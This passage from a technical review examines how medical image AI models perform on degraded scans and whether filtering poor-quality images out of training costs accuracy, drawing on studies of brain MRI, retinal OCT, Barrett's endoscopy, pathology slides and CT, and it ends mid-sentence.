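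Small differences between distortions can matter too. The scaphoid network lost 14.7 points with gray noise but only 9.8 with color noise of the same strength. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the training X-rays were all gray. Another possibility is that independent noise in the three color channels partly cancels out when the network combines them.

### Why the failure can be silent

Most classifiers finish by converting their scores into shares that add up to 1. For scores $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, the share given to answer $k$ is

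$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the score is 4 for "bleeding" and 1 for "no bleeding", the model assigns bleeding a 95% probability. The formula does not measure whether the scan resembles the training images, and "unreadable" is not a possible answer unless the developer adds it. If motion arcs raise the bleeding score enough on a scan without bleeding, the model produces a false alarm with high confidence.

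Vision-language models give written answers to questions about images, so they can respond that an image is too poor to read. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They took 200 brain MRI images, 200 retinal scans and 200 chest X-rays, half of them normal and half showing disease, and added weak or strong noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. The weak artifacts left the images readable, while the strong ones were meant to make them impossible to classify reliably.

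On average, the models flagged poor quality in only 19.4% of the strongly damaged MRI images, 12.8% of the retinal scans and 11.5% of the X-rays. These averages slightly understate how well the models performed because they include rotated images, in which the anatomy is intact. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of MRI images with strong noise when it could answer freely, but only 5.1% when it had to answer with just a category. An application that accepts only "normal" or "diseased" can therefore suppress a warning that the model would otherwise give.

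Most of those models date from 2024. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, tested 40 models, including GPT-5.1, on multiple-choice questions about medical images. To estimate confidence, they asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of choices and $H$ is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. $C$, the model's confidence, is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0 if it spreads its answers evenly across the choices. Average confidence was higher than accuracy for every model, and the gap grew as the images got worse.

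The growth of the gap is more informative than its size because $C$ is not the probability that an answer is right. For example, with four choices, a model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten has a $C$ of about 0.77. Consistency may also differ from the confidence a model would state if asked.

### How much accuracy recent models lose

Liu and colleagues also tried to separate model errors from errors caused by lost information. Three radiologists set the damage levels so that a diagnosis remained possible, and the team discarded images in which the damage had erased the information needed to answer the question. Across the 40 models, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points. The average fall was 5.4 points for artifacts such as those from incomplete MRI measurements, and 2.0 points for changes in intensity. The paper's abstract refers to a "severe accuracy collapse", which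 is hard to reconcile with these averages, although the losses were larger at the higher damage level.

Weak artifacts also lowered average accuracy by fairly little in Cheng and colleagues' test, about 2 percentage points on MRI, 5 on retinal scans and 6 on X-rays. But the models had started at only 60% to 65% on a task where guessing gives 50%, so they had little room to fall. The worst case was BiomedCLIP, a medical model, which dropped from 76.0% to 46.6% on noisy X-rays. Some alterations helped. Cropping brain images raised one Claude model's accuracy by 13% of its original value, probably by removing blank background. The team counted refusals as errors, so some of the changes may reflect how often a model declined to answer.

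Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MedFM-Robust* that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 36.1 points from an accuracy of 67.0% on clean images, whereas it lost only 2.5 points in Liu and colleagues' test. Harsher distortions can't fully explain the difference, because the other models Cui and colleagues tested on this task lost fewer than 8 points. Until the difference is explained, neither figure is a safe estimate of how the model would perform in a hospital.

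The study closest to the filtering problem used microscope slides of nerve tumors. In *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*, Hellmann, Anokhin and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish neurofibromas, schwannomas and hybrids of the two. For training, they outlined typical tumor areas by hand and left out artifacts, atypical tissue and unclear regions. They then tested the models on 17 slides of hybrid tumors from another source. Among the models that classified each slide patch by patch, the one that did best in validation recognized only about 39% of the hybrids.

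Hellmann and colleagues say a key cause of the decline was that the training and test images had different artifacts. Despite the manual selection, the training data still contained pen marks and staircase-shaped edges, whereas the test slides had blur and local scanning faults. This is plausible, but the test slides also came from different scanners, and no experiment separated the two causes. Another model in the study reached 96% on the same slides, but that was the best test result among many configurations, and a model that always answered "hybrid" would have scored 100% because every test slide was a hybrid.

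None of these tests shows that filtering caused the failures, because none compared the same model trained with and without damaged images. For proprietary models, outsiders don't know whether the training data included damaged scans. Fragility can also depend on the training method. Cui and colleagues adapted two models that outline regions in medical images, using the same datasets but different methods. They measured overlap with the reference outline as the shared area divided by the total area the two outlines cover. Distortion reduced this overlap by an average of 0.025 when training adjusted all of a model's weights, and by 0.048 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

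## Which experiments show that removal costs accuracy on damaged images?

Researchers can train one model on clean images and another on damaged ones to see whether errors on damaged images come from lost information or from the model's training. *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images* (2025) reports such a comparison with simulated artifacts. A classifier trained on clean CT images got every clean test image right, but only 38.7% of images with a ring artifact. A second classifier, trained on images with rings, got 99.9% of images with rings right. The rings had therefore hidden almost nothing the task required, and the first classifier failed because of its training.

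The second classifier also got 90.6% of clean images right, so training on damaged images prepared it for clean ones far better than the reverse. Noise gave a similar but weaker result. The clean-trained classifier scored 52.3% on noisy images, while a noise-trained one scored 81.0% on clean images. A classifier trained on rotated images, however, scored only 49.3% on the originals. One possible reason is that a model trained on images with rings or noise has to rely on features that remain visible despite the damage, and clean images contain those features too. Rotation hides nothing, so training on rotated images doesn't require a model to rely on such features.

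A task on which a model scores 100% is easier than most clinical tasks, and few developers would train only on damaged images. They usually choose between clean images alone and the natural mixture of clean and damaged ones. Several teams have compared these two options on real scans.

### Brain scans after surgery

Surgeons remove as much of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, as they safely can, and an MRI scan within 72 hours of surgery shows what is left. The remaining tumor is often small and scattered, and bleeding can look much like it. In *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation*, Helland, Bouget and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline remaining tumor on the scans of 423 patients from hospitals in Trondheim, Norway, and Gothenburg, Sweden.

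A neurosurgeon rated the quality of every scan and of every hand-drawn outline, and the team reduced the ratings to high or low. It then trained the same network on four selections of the data. All four models faced the same unfiltered test patients:

| Scans used for training | Average Dice score | Distance between outlines | Tumor-free patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.611 | 11.4 mm | 26.3% |
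| High-quality images only | 0.530 | 24.8 mm | 13.3% |
| High-quality outlines only | 0.598 | 11.8 mm | 24.0% |
| High quality on both counts | 0.519 | 23.5 mm | 18.2% |

The distance is the largest gap between the two outlines, ignoring the 5% of points where they lie furthest apart. "Tumor-free" includes patients with less than 0.175 ml of tumor, an amount too small to distinguish reliably from other bright tissue.

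Deleting the poor images lowered the average Dice score by 0.08. All four models scored about the same on patients with good images and good outlines, so the image filter did not help there, and the loss came from the poor images. Of the 274 patients with remaining tumor, 113 (41%) came from Gothenburg, where nearly all the images were poor. If poor images made up 41% of that group and scores on good images did not change, the filter lowered Dice by about 0.20 per poor image. The true figure is somewhat lower if Trondheim also had many poor images. Because the filter did not improve scores on good images, the break-even prevalence is zero, and the filter would lower the average score wherever some of the images are poor.

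Helland and colleagues also report that the Dice score fell by 0.127 (confidence interval 0.074 to 0.179) from high to low image quality. This figure is the difference between good and poor *test* images across all four models. It therefore includes the effect of detail that poor images lack however the developer trained the model, and doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

Filtering by the quality of the outlines removed a third of the data and lowered the Dice score by only 0.013. When a second neurosurgeon rated the Gothenburg outlines, the two raters agreed only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.23, against 0.96 for the images), so the filter removed outlines partly at random. The small drop might mean that badly drawn outlines add little to training, but it may mostly show that the network could do nearly as well with a third less data.

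The image-filtered model had fewer scans to learn from than the outline-filtered model, because the team did not match the sizes of the training sets. The first neurosurgeon rated only 14 of Gothenburg's 187 images as good, so at most 250 of the 423 patients (59%) can have passed the image filter, compared with about two-thirds for the outline filter. Unless many of Trondheim's images also failed, that difference is too small to explain why the image filter reduced accuracy six times as much as the outline filter did.

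A more serious problem is that image quality depended almost entirely on the hospital. Gothenburg's scans had slices about 5 mm thick and Trondheim's about 1 mm, and thickness was the main reason for a low rating. The image filter therefore removed nearly all of Gothenburg's scans from the training set. The model's poor results there could reflect other differences between the hospitals, such as their scanners. The study is good evidence against removing a hospital's ordinary scans from training and then using the model at that hospital, but it is much weaker evidence about motion or other artifacts that affect only some of a hospital's scans.

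An automated filter might have made the opposite choice. When the team ran MRQy, an open-source tool for measuring MRI quality, it often scored the 5 mm scans above the sharper ones on several measures. MRQy examines one slice at a time, so it doesn't detect the loss of detail between slices.

### Eye scans with a weak signal

Koyama, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Signal-Strength Filtering on 3D Convolutional Neural Network–Based Visual Field Estimation*, ran a larger comparison that also controlled for the size of the training set. Their network used optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which image the layers of the retina with light, to estimate the patient's visual field, meaning how faint a light the eye can detect at each point of its view. The correct answers came from a separate test in which patients responded to lights, so a weak scan did not make them unreliable.

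OCT machines give each scan a signal-strength score, and researchers using this manufacturer's machines commonly discard scans that score below 7. The dataset contained 79,803 scans paired with visual field tests, from 8,511 patients at five Japanese institutions, and 14.5% of the scans scored below 7. Koyama and colleagues trained one model on training scans of every quality and another on only those scoring 7 or more, then tested both on the same patients without filtering their scans. They also trained a third model on scans of mixed quality, using only as many as the filtered set contained.

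| Model, compared with the filtered one | Error on weak scans | Error on good scans |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 0.42 to 0.47 dB lower | No significant difference |
| All qualities, same number of scans | 0.37 to 0.48 dB lower | 0.05 to 0.09 dB higher |

The ranges cover four measures of error, two for single points in the visual field and two for its overall level. For single points, the unfiltered model's average error was about 4 dB, so filtering made the estimates on weak scans roughly a tenth worse. This would barely show in an average over all scans. On the wider of the two visual field tests, weak scans made up 15% of the total, so an extra 0.44 dB of error on them adds only 0.07 dB to the overall average.

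The third model still showed the benefit, so a larger training set can't be the whole explanation. That model was slightly worse on good scans because weak scans had replaced some of the good ones in its training. This tradeoff matters to a developer who can store or process only a fixed number of scans. Given these gains and losses, filtering would break even if somewhere between 10% and 20% of scans were weak. The dataset's 14.5% falls within that range, so filtering would make little difference to the average error. A developer with no such limit can keep the weak scans without giving up any good ones, and in that comparison filtering brought no significant gain.

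Koyama and colleagues got most of the benefit from a quarter of the weak scans. Adding that quarter to the good scans reduced error at single points by 0.35 dB on the wider test, compared with 0.44 dB for adding all the weak scans. On a test of central vision, the reductions were 0.42 and 0.47 dB. The researchers drew each partial sample only once per fold, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a developer who can't process every weak scan may still get much of the benefit from some of them.

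Scans with weak signals tended to come from eyes with worse vision, so the filter removed sicker eyes along with poor images. The filtered model's errors on weak scans might have come more from the loss of sicker eyes than from the loss of poor images. To check, the team divided the weak test scans by how much vision the patient had lost. The unfiltered model had a lower average error in the mild, moderate and severe groups, although its advantage was smaller and less stable in the mild group.

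The experiment may also underestimate how much filtering reduces accuracy in practice, because it used an unfiltered validation set to choose the best point in training for both models. A developer who filters the whole collection has no low-quality scans to guide that choice.

All the scans came from one manufacturer's machines, and the team tested only one type of network, at institutions that had supplied training data. Koyama and colleagues also limit their conclusion to networks that take the raw scan as input. The case for exclusion is stronger for systems that first measure the thickness of the retina's layers, because a weak signal can corrupt those measurements. In their own network, error rose gradually as the signal weakened, and they found nothing special about a score of 7.

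### A cancer detector trained on experts' images

A dataset can be filtered without anyone deleting an image if all its images come from people who are unusually good at taking them. This is common in endoscopy, where a doctor examines the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube. Doctors use endoscopy to look for early cancerous growth, or neoplasia, in patients with Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the lower gullet that raises the risk of cancer. To get a clear view, they have to wash the surface and expand the esophagus properly. Developers usually get their images from specialists at academic centers, but general endoscopists at community hospitals do most of the routine checks.

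Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, measured what happens to a detector trained this way. Their group had earlier found that endoscopy models coped badly with artificially degraded images, and this time they used real ones. They trained the detector on roughly a thousand still images taken by experts. For each of 117 other patients, they then picked three video frames of the same place in the esophagus, with high, moderate and low quality. Since the same patients appear at every level, differences in disease can't explain a fall in the scores. They also built an improved detector and gave it the same test:

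| Frame quality | Expert-trained: sensitivity | Expert-trained: specificity | Improved: sensitivity | Improved: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 67% | 88% | 81% |
| Moderate | 62% | 78% | 87% | 84% |
| Low | 47% | 83% | 78% | 77% |

The expert-trained detector missed 15 of every 100 cases of neoplasia on high-quality frames and 53 of every 100 on low-quality frames. It raised fewer false alarms on the low-quality frames, whereas motion made the Danish stroke tool raise more. Jong and colleagues speculate that the detector treated blur and bad lighting as signs of healthy tissue because neither is typical of neoplasia.

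Accuracy would hide these missed cases, as it did in the Danish retinal study. If 5% of patients had neoplasia, the detector's accuracy would rise from about 68% on high-quality frames to 81% on low-quality ones.

The weighted average used earlier for accuracy at deployment gives an idea of the effect on a clinic. Suppose that half the patients with neoplasia have high-quality images, 30% moderate and 20% low. The expert-trained detector's sensitivity would be

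$$0.5 \times 85 + 0.3 \times 62 + 0.2 \times 47 = 70.5\%$$

A test on high-quality images would have promised 85%. The improved detector would reach 85.7% with the same mix, but only part of that improvement can come from more varied training images. The team changed three things at once. It trained on video frames, which vary more in quality than stills that a doctor chose to save. It replaced pretraining on everyday photographs with pretraining on 5 million endoscopic images. (Pretraining is a first round of training on general material.) It also switched to a newer network architecture. Tests of each change alone gave these AUCs:

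| Change to the expert-trained detector | High quality | Moderate quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 80% | 71% |
| Varied video frames | 87% | 85% | 76% |
| Endoscopic pretraining | 95% | 89% | 76% |
| New architecture | 84% | 78% | 64% |
| All three | 92% | 93% | 85% |

Varied frames raised the AUC on low-quality images by 5 points, but if the frames made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six (p = 0.17). Pretraining raised the AUC by the same amount. The frames also raised it by 4 or 5 points at every level of image quality, including the best, so the gain may have little to do with damage. The test images were themselves video frames, so training on video may have helped simply because the training images resembled the test images.

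The sensitivity figures are stronger evidence for training on varied frames. From high to low image quality, the expert-trained detector lost 38 points of sensitivity, while the one trained on varied frames lost 11. Their AUCs fell by almost the same amount, 12 and 11 points. Since AUC doesn't depend on the decision threshold, this suggests that varied training mainly kept the detector from classifying poor images as healthy, and did much less to help it rank diseased cases above healthy ones in those images.

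The video set was also about ten times as large as the set of stills, though it came from the same patients. To check whether size explained the result, Jong and colleagues trained another detector on a video set no larger than the set of stills. They report a comparable trend and conclude that the variety of the images mattered more than their number.

### Would more clean images have been enough?

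A detector trained on a thousand images might be fragile simply because it has seen so few. Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett’s neoplasia*, provide a useful check, because they tested a much larger system trained only on high-quality images. CADe 1.0 learned from about 14,000 of them, after pretraining on the same 5 million endoscopic images. Its successor, CADe 2.0, used about 39,000 images of varied quality. The test had 119 frames with neoplasia and 277 without at each level of quality:

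| Frame quality | CADe 1.0: neoplasia found | CADe 2.0: neoplasia found | CADe 1.0: specificity | CADe 2.0: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 111 of 119 | 112 of 119 | 67.3% | 82.4% |
| Moderate | 89 of 119 | 98 of 119 | 71.5% | 84.1% |
| Low | 73 of 119 | 93 of 119 | 77.3% | 89.2% |

CADe 1.0 found 38 fewer cases on low-quality frames than on high-quality ones, so 14,000 clean images and a large round of pretraining had not made it reliable on low-quality frames. On those frames, CADe 2.0 found 20 more cases than CADe 1.0 and raised fewer false alarms. The two were nearly equal in sensitivity on high-quality frames. We would expect this pattern if varied training images helped, although CADe 1.0 had little room to improve on the high-quality frames.

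The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from variety, because CADe 2.0 had six changes, including a network with more than six times as many adjustable weights, and the team says it is hard to tell which contributed most. Its specificity rose by 15 points on high-quality frames and 12 on low-quality ones, so something other than training on poor images must have helped too. CADe 2.0 still missed 26 of the 119 cases on low-quality frames.

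In both endoscopy studies, the poor frames came from experts' videos, because neoplasia is too rare at community hospitals for the group to collect enough images there. Frames taken by less experienced doctors may be worse or have different flaws.

### Keeping poor images that still show the lesion

In the smaller endoscopy study, the team kept training frames with blur or bad lighting but left out those in which the damage completely hid the lesion. This ensured that neoplasia was visible in every training frame labeled as neoplastic.

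A study of stroke scans suggests why that distinction matters. Moreau, Mechtouff and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast quality control for segmentation task based on deep learning models*, trained a network to outline stroke damage on CT slices. They measured how well the damaged area stood out from the rest of the brain:

$$F = \frac{(\mu_{\text{lesion}} - \mu_{\text{background}})^2}{\sigma_{\text{lesion}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{background}}^2}$$

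Here $\mu$ is a region's average brightness and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, which measures how much the brightness varies. The team deleted slices with a value below 0.05. If brightness varies equally in both regions, their averages then differ by less than about a third of a standard deviation, so the damage almost blends into the surrounding brain.

The network trained on the remaining 60% of the data performed about as well as the original, and training took almost 30% less time. The deleted slices added so little because the stroke damage was too faint on CT. Unreliable labels were probably not the main reason, since the outlines for these slices came from MRI scans taken days later. Moreau and colleagues also report equal performance on all the images of another database. But one of their two outside databases included only patients whose strokes the annotators could outline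 accurately on CT, which would have excluded some of the hardest cases.

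## In which experiments did removal cost little, or help?

Like Moreau and colleagues, other teams have found that deleting poor images did little harm, and a few have found that it helped. These results are easier to understand once we know what each filter removed, how much damage remained in the training set, and whether the test included damaged images.

### Small differences on average

Doctors often inject a contrast agent before a breast MRI so that tumors show up brightly. Brock, Markale and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of dominant sequence artifacts on generative AI for virtual contrast-enhancement*, trained networks to predict the contrast-enhanced image from scans taken without the agent. One input was a diffusion-weighted scan, which reflects how freely water moves through tissue. These scans often have artifacts, either falsely bright areas or dark areas where the signal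 has dropped out.

A program scored the artifacts on every slice from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The team trained one network on all the slices from 1,521 examinations and another without the 11% of slices that scored 4. It then tested both on 216 other examinations and removed nothing from those. Filtering raised the average structural similarity index (SSIM), on which 1 means identical to the real contrast-enhanced image, from 0.843 to 0.849. It made no significant difference to squared error or to any comparison of the 61 lesions that experts had outlined. Three readers also compared the two networks' images without knowing which was which:

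| Images compared | Reader | Preferred filtered network | Preferred unfiltered network | Comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 lesions | 1 | 13 | 31 | 13 |
| 61 lesions | 2 | 18 | 28 | 11 |
| 61 lesions | 3 | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| 200 slices with severe artifacts | 1 | 92 | 32 | 76 |
| 200 slices with severe artifacts | 2 | 60 | 99 | 41 |
| 200 slices with severe artifacts | 3 | 49 | 26 | 125 |

For the remaining four or five lesions, the reader saw no enhancement in either image. On the slices with severe artifacts, the readers agreed about as often as expected by chance (kappa between −0.035 and 0.134), so their preferences are weak evidence.

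The difference was small partly because the filtered training set still contained many damaged slices. About 36% of all slices had scores of 2 or 3, meaning moderate artifacts, and these made up roughly 40% of the slices left after filtering. The network also received other types of scan, which could be intact where the diffusion scan was damaged. The program that scored the artifacts was only about 60% accurate on its five-level scale, so filtering probably deleted some acceptable slices and kept some bad ones.

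Even the small gain in SSIM may have little to do with artifacts. The hospital used two scanners, and the gain was 0.0115 on one and 0.0028 on the other. The scanner with the larger gain had fewer severe artifacts, and it supplied only 19% of the training examinations but 43% of the test examinations. Filtering probably removed more slices from the other scanner, which would have brought the mix of scanners in the training set slightly closer to that in the test set.

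Brock and colleagues also warn that signal loss can harm the network's results in use. Among 12 lesions crossed by slices with severe signal loss, the filtered network made larger errors when more of a lesion's slices were affected (a correlation of 0.478). The warning is reasonable, but this evidence for it is weak, because a correlation of that size among 12 lesions has a p-value of about 0.12, not the 0.025 they report.

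In a study of retinal photographs, a tiny change in the average concealed larger changes in opposite directions. Kanagalingam, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBlur*, trained a network on EyePACS, a public collection of 88,702 photographs, to grade diabetic retinopathy on five levels. Their method adds copies of the photographs with so much blur that the blood vessels disappear, and trains the network to give all five grades equal probability on those copies. In one experiment they also deleted the original photographs that a quality check had rated "Reject", for example because of severe blur or uneven lighting. They measured accuracy on three other collections:

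| Test collection | Images | All photographs in training | Rejected photographs deleted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messidor-1 | 1,200 | 62.9% | 66.0% | +3.1 |
| Messidor-2 | 1,748 | 74.9% | 73.7% | −1.2 |
| APTOS | 3,662 | 68.0% | 65.7% | −2.3 |
| Average of the three | | 68.6% | 68.5% | −0.1 |

That average gives the smallest collection as much weight as the largest. If every image counts equally, filtering lowers accuracy from 68.9% to 67.9%. In a separate test on images from two types of camera absent from training, filtering raised accuracy by 0.7 and 0.2 points.

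Kanagalingam and colleagues report that the unfiltered network's accuracy varied by less than one point between training runs on each collection. They give no such variation for the filtered network, so its figures may come from a single run. They say in one place that they filtered the training data, and in another that they filtered both the training and test data. The filtered network lost accuracy on two of the test collections, and if those were filtered too, it did so on easier photographs. They credit their blur method for the small average change, but they did not repeat the comparison with ordinary training, which most developers would use.

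In both experiments, filtering also left the network with fewer images. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of removing artifacts from the effect of having fewer images. A scanned microscope slide is too large for most networks, so developers cut it into small square tiles. The team trained networks to tell lung cancer from normal tissue under four rules about how much of a tile an artifact could cover. Every network trained on 18,183 tiles, with the same number of cancer and normal tiles from each patient.

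| Artifact allowed in a training tile | Accuracy on artifact-free tiles |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| Up to 1% of the tile | 89.2% |
| Up to 5% of the tile | 89.2% |
| Any amount | 88.0% |

The strictest rule had the lowest accuracy, even though the test contained only artifact-free tiles, which should have favored it. But the differences were small. Accuracy across the three training runs under that rule had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the 5,042 test tiles came from only ten patients.

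The rules also changed which errors the networks made. Under the strictest rule, the network recognized 87.3% of cancer tiles and 87.6% of normal ones. When tiles could contain up to 5% artifact, the network recognized 92.7% of cancer tiles but about 80% of normal ones. Nearly three-quarters of the test tiles were cancer, so the gain on cancer tiles raised overall accuracy more than the loss on normal tiles lowered it. The unweighted average of the two rates was slightly higher under the strictest rule, at about 87% compared with 86%.

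The supplement reports a second test that included tiles with artifacts. It used 11,167 tiles from the same ten patients, and accuracy under the four rules ranged only from 80.9% to 81.9%, so training on damaged tiles brought no obvious benefit even when the test included them. But this test also included tiles that were up to 90% empty background, compared with a limit of 30% in the first test. The reported accuracy covers all the tiles together, so it could hide a gain on the damaged ones.

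Using training sets of equal size made the comparison fair, but it means the experiment measures only the effect of what the tiles contained, not the effect of having fewer. A developer who filters has no way to replace the lost tiles. Before the team equalized the sets, the strictest rule had cut the supply from 45,211 tiles to 25,748, a loss of 43%.

### When the best choice depends on the task

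The value of poor images can depend on what the model has to predict from them. Tang, Rajwa and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Clinical Image Quality on Efficient Foundation Model Finetuning*, had 483 prostate MRI examinations from 21 centers, of which radiologists had rated only 31 as poor. The team started with ProFound, a model that other prostate scans had already trained, and trained it further on three selections of these examinations. It made slightly rotated and shifted copies of the scans until each selection had 1,080 examples:

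| Selection | Good examinations | Poor examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Good only | 180, about 6 versions of each | None |
| Mixed | 180, about 3 versions of each | 16, about 34 versions of each |
| Poor only | None | 16, about 68 versions of each |

Three of the four tasks used PI-RADS, a score from 1 to 5 that radiologists give a prostate scan according to how likely it is to show significant cancer. The fourth used the Gleason score, which pathologists assign by examining tissue under a microscope. Tang and colleagues tested the models on sets of 60 examinations in which the ratio of good to poor ranged from 14:1 to 2:1, and they reached a different recommendation for one of the tasks:

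| Task | Recommended training set |
|---|---|
| Predict the exact PI-RADS score | Mixed |
| Is PI-RADS 3 or higher? | Good only |
| Is PI-RADS 4 or higher? | Mixed |
| Is the Gleason score 3+4 or higher? | Mixed |

In predicting whether PI-RADS was 3 or higher, the model trained only on good examinations beat the mixed model at most ratios of poor to good test scans. Its performance stayed steady as the share of poor scans rose, while the mixed model's got worse. In predicting whether PI-RADS was 4 or higher, the mixed model improved as the share of poor scans rose.

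Unreliable labels might explain the result for scores of 3 or higher, because a radiologist reading a poor scan may assign the wrong score. But the labels for the other two PI-RADS tasks came from the same readings, and training on the mixed set gave better results on both.

The mixed set also doesn't represent unfiltered data well. Poor examinations made up 6% of the collection, but copying raised them to half of the mixed training set, and all of them came from 16 patients. The mixed model may have done worse on one task because it had adapted too closely to those patients. A model trained with the natural share of poor examinations might have done better, but the team did not test one.

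The test at a ratio of 2:1 has a further problem. It needed 20 poor examinations, but only 15 of the 31 remained after 16 went into the mixed training set. Tang and colleagues write that they drew the test examinations from those left over after training, but they don't explain how they reached 20. If they used some examinations twice, the test contains less information than its size suggests. If they took some from the training set, the mixed model was tested on examinations it had been trained on. This matters because the mixed model's only significant lead over the good-only model on whether the PI-RADS score was 4 or higher came at this ratio.

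The other ratios have a milder version of the problem. The team drew five test samples at each ratio and compared the models' scores across them. At 5:1, each sample included 10 poor examinations from a pool of 15, so many of the same patients appeared in several samples. The p-values therefore probably overstate how certain the differences are.

The model trained only on poor examinations generally did worst. On average, starting from the already trained ProFound model raised accuracy by 12.55% with good examinations and 8.34% with the mixed set, but brought no benefit with poor ones (−0.31%). Tang and colleagues attribute this to image quality. However, the poor-only model also learned from 16 patients instead of 180, which alone could have made it much less accurate.

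### Gains from deleting empty or irrelevant images

Parreño Centeno and colleagues found a larger effect in a second task, which was to decide whether a slide of a lymph node contained cancer that had spread from the breast. Their network received 4,000 patches from each of 244 slides and gave one answer per slide. When the patches came at random from anywhere on the slide, including the bare glass around the tissue, the AUC was 0.758. The team then removed some patches before drawing the 4,000:

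| Patches removed | Change in AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% background | +0.082 | +0.034 to +0.132 |
| More than 20% artifact | No clear change | |
| More than 10% artifact | No clear change | |
| More than 0.1% artifact | −0.047 | −0.074 to −0.020 |

Removing background helped because tissue could take its place. A filter that limited both background and artifacts raised the share of patches containing tumor from 1.1% to 5.6%.

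The same reasoning may explain why the strictest artifact filter did harm. Artifacts such as folds lie on the tissue, so a filter that rejects patches with even a trace of artifact mostly rejects tissue, and the random draw then replaces it with more bare glass. Parreño Centeno and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but one of their results supports it. The 0.1% limit did no such harm when they combined it with a limit on background, and the network then averaged an AUC of 0.847 across training runs, well above random sampling.

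The gain of 0.082 also looks less impressive compared with ordinary practice. Software for this kind of network normally finds the tissue and ignores the bare glass. With that standard step, which drew on a different pool of patches, the same network averaged an AUC of 0.886. The filters removed patches from both the training and test slides and would do the same in use, so the network would never receive the kinds of patches missing from its training.

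Lin, Krainovic and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI With Data Filtering* that every filter they tried helped. An MRI scan is faster if the scanner skips most of its measurements, and a network can then estimate the full image from the rest. They gathered scans from 18 public sources and compared a network trained on 120,000 slices with networks trained on filtered versions of the same set.

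One filter removed dark or blurry slices. It rejected a slice if its brightest point was at most 11% as bright as the scan's brightest point, or if edges took up at most 1.7% of its pixels. Another filter kept the slices that most resembled a small hand-picked set of target images, regardless of their quality. A variant also showed the network slices more often if they matched many target images.

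The team measured the results with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{(\text{peak brightness})^2}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

| Filter | Slices kept | Average PSNR on 48 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 | 39.99 dB |
| Dark and blurry slices removed | 80,000 | 40.19 dB |
| Most similar slices kept | 40,000 | 40.38 dB |
| Both filters | 40,000 | 40.42 dB |
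| Most similar slices kept, frequent matches shown more often | 40,000 | 40.60 dB |

Removing dark and blurry slices raised PSNR by 0.20 dB, a drop of about 4.5% in squared error. The best filter raised PSNR by 0.61 dB, a drop of about 13%. Measured by SSIM, the best filter improved results on 46 of the 48 test sets and helped about as much as tripling the amount of unfiltered data.

Most of that benefit came from discarding irrelevant scans. Only 1% of the slices in this training set came from the four sources that supplied the main test images. The similarity filter kept nearly all of those, and almost everything it removed came from a different kind of scan, which records a whole volume at once. Filtering helped less as the share of relevant slices in the unfiltered set rose, and it could make the results worse when every slice came from the four main sources. In a separate experiment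 on reconstructing whole volumes, filtering raised SSIM by 0.001, which Lin and colleagues don't regard as meaningful.

The filter for dark and blurry slices is closer to what developers usually mean by quality filtering, and it helped even though it removed a third of the data. But the team chose the test images by hand and left out those with scanner artifacts. The experiment therefore shows that this filter improves reconstruction of good scans, but not how it affects scans with artifacts.

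### When deletion is the better choice

Deletion is easiest to defend when an image contains no information the model can use, as with bare glass on a microscope slide or Moreau and colleagues' nearly invisible strokes. But an image that looks hopeless may still contain enough for the task. For example, motion can hide a small bleed in a brain scan but leave a large tumor clearly visible.

Testing a model trained on clean images also can't show whether a group of damaged images is worth keeping. In the CT experiment with simulated rings, such a model got most of the damaged images wrong, although the rings hid almost none of the information needed to get them right. To find out, a developer has to train a model on some of the damaged images and check whether it does better than chance on the others.

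Another good reason for deletion is an untrustworthy label. Suppose the answer is yes or no, and a label has a chance $\eta$ of being wrong. A correct label pushes the model toward the right answer and a wrong one pushes it away, so the average push is proportional to

$$(1-\eta) - \eta = 1 - 2\eta$$

By this measure, a label with a 10% chance of error keeps 80% of its value, and one with a 30% chance keeps 40%. The value falls to zero only when the chance of error is 50%. Moderate doubt about a label is therefore a weak reason to delete an image, especially if damaged images are scarce.

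Label errors that lean in one direction are much more harmful. If readers tend to call a blurred scan normal because they can't see a lesion in it, the model will learn that blur means normal, and more scans of the same kind will strengthen the mistake. Deleting these scans is better than training on them with their current labels, unless a biopsy or a repeat scan can supply a better label. Tiles from microscope slides can have a related error. In the lung experiment, every tile took the label of the larger region it came from, so a tile in which a fold hid all the cancer would still be labeled "cancer". Deletion is less certain to help with hand-drawn labels, since removing poorly drawn outlines in the glioblastoma study slightly lowered the Dice score.

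Damage also matters more when it appears in the image the model must learn to produce. A network that sharpens, completes or converts scans trains on pairs, each with an input and a target image. Suppose a share $q$ of the targets contain an artifact $a$ on top of the true image $y$, and nothing in the input reveals which ones. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible targets:

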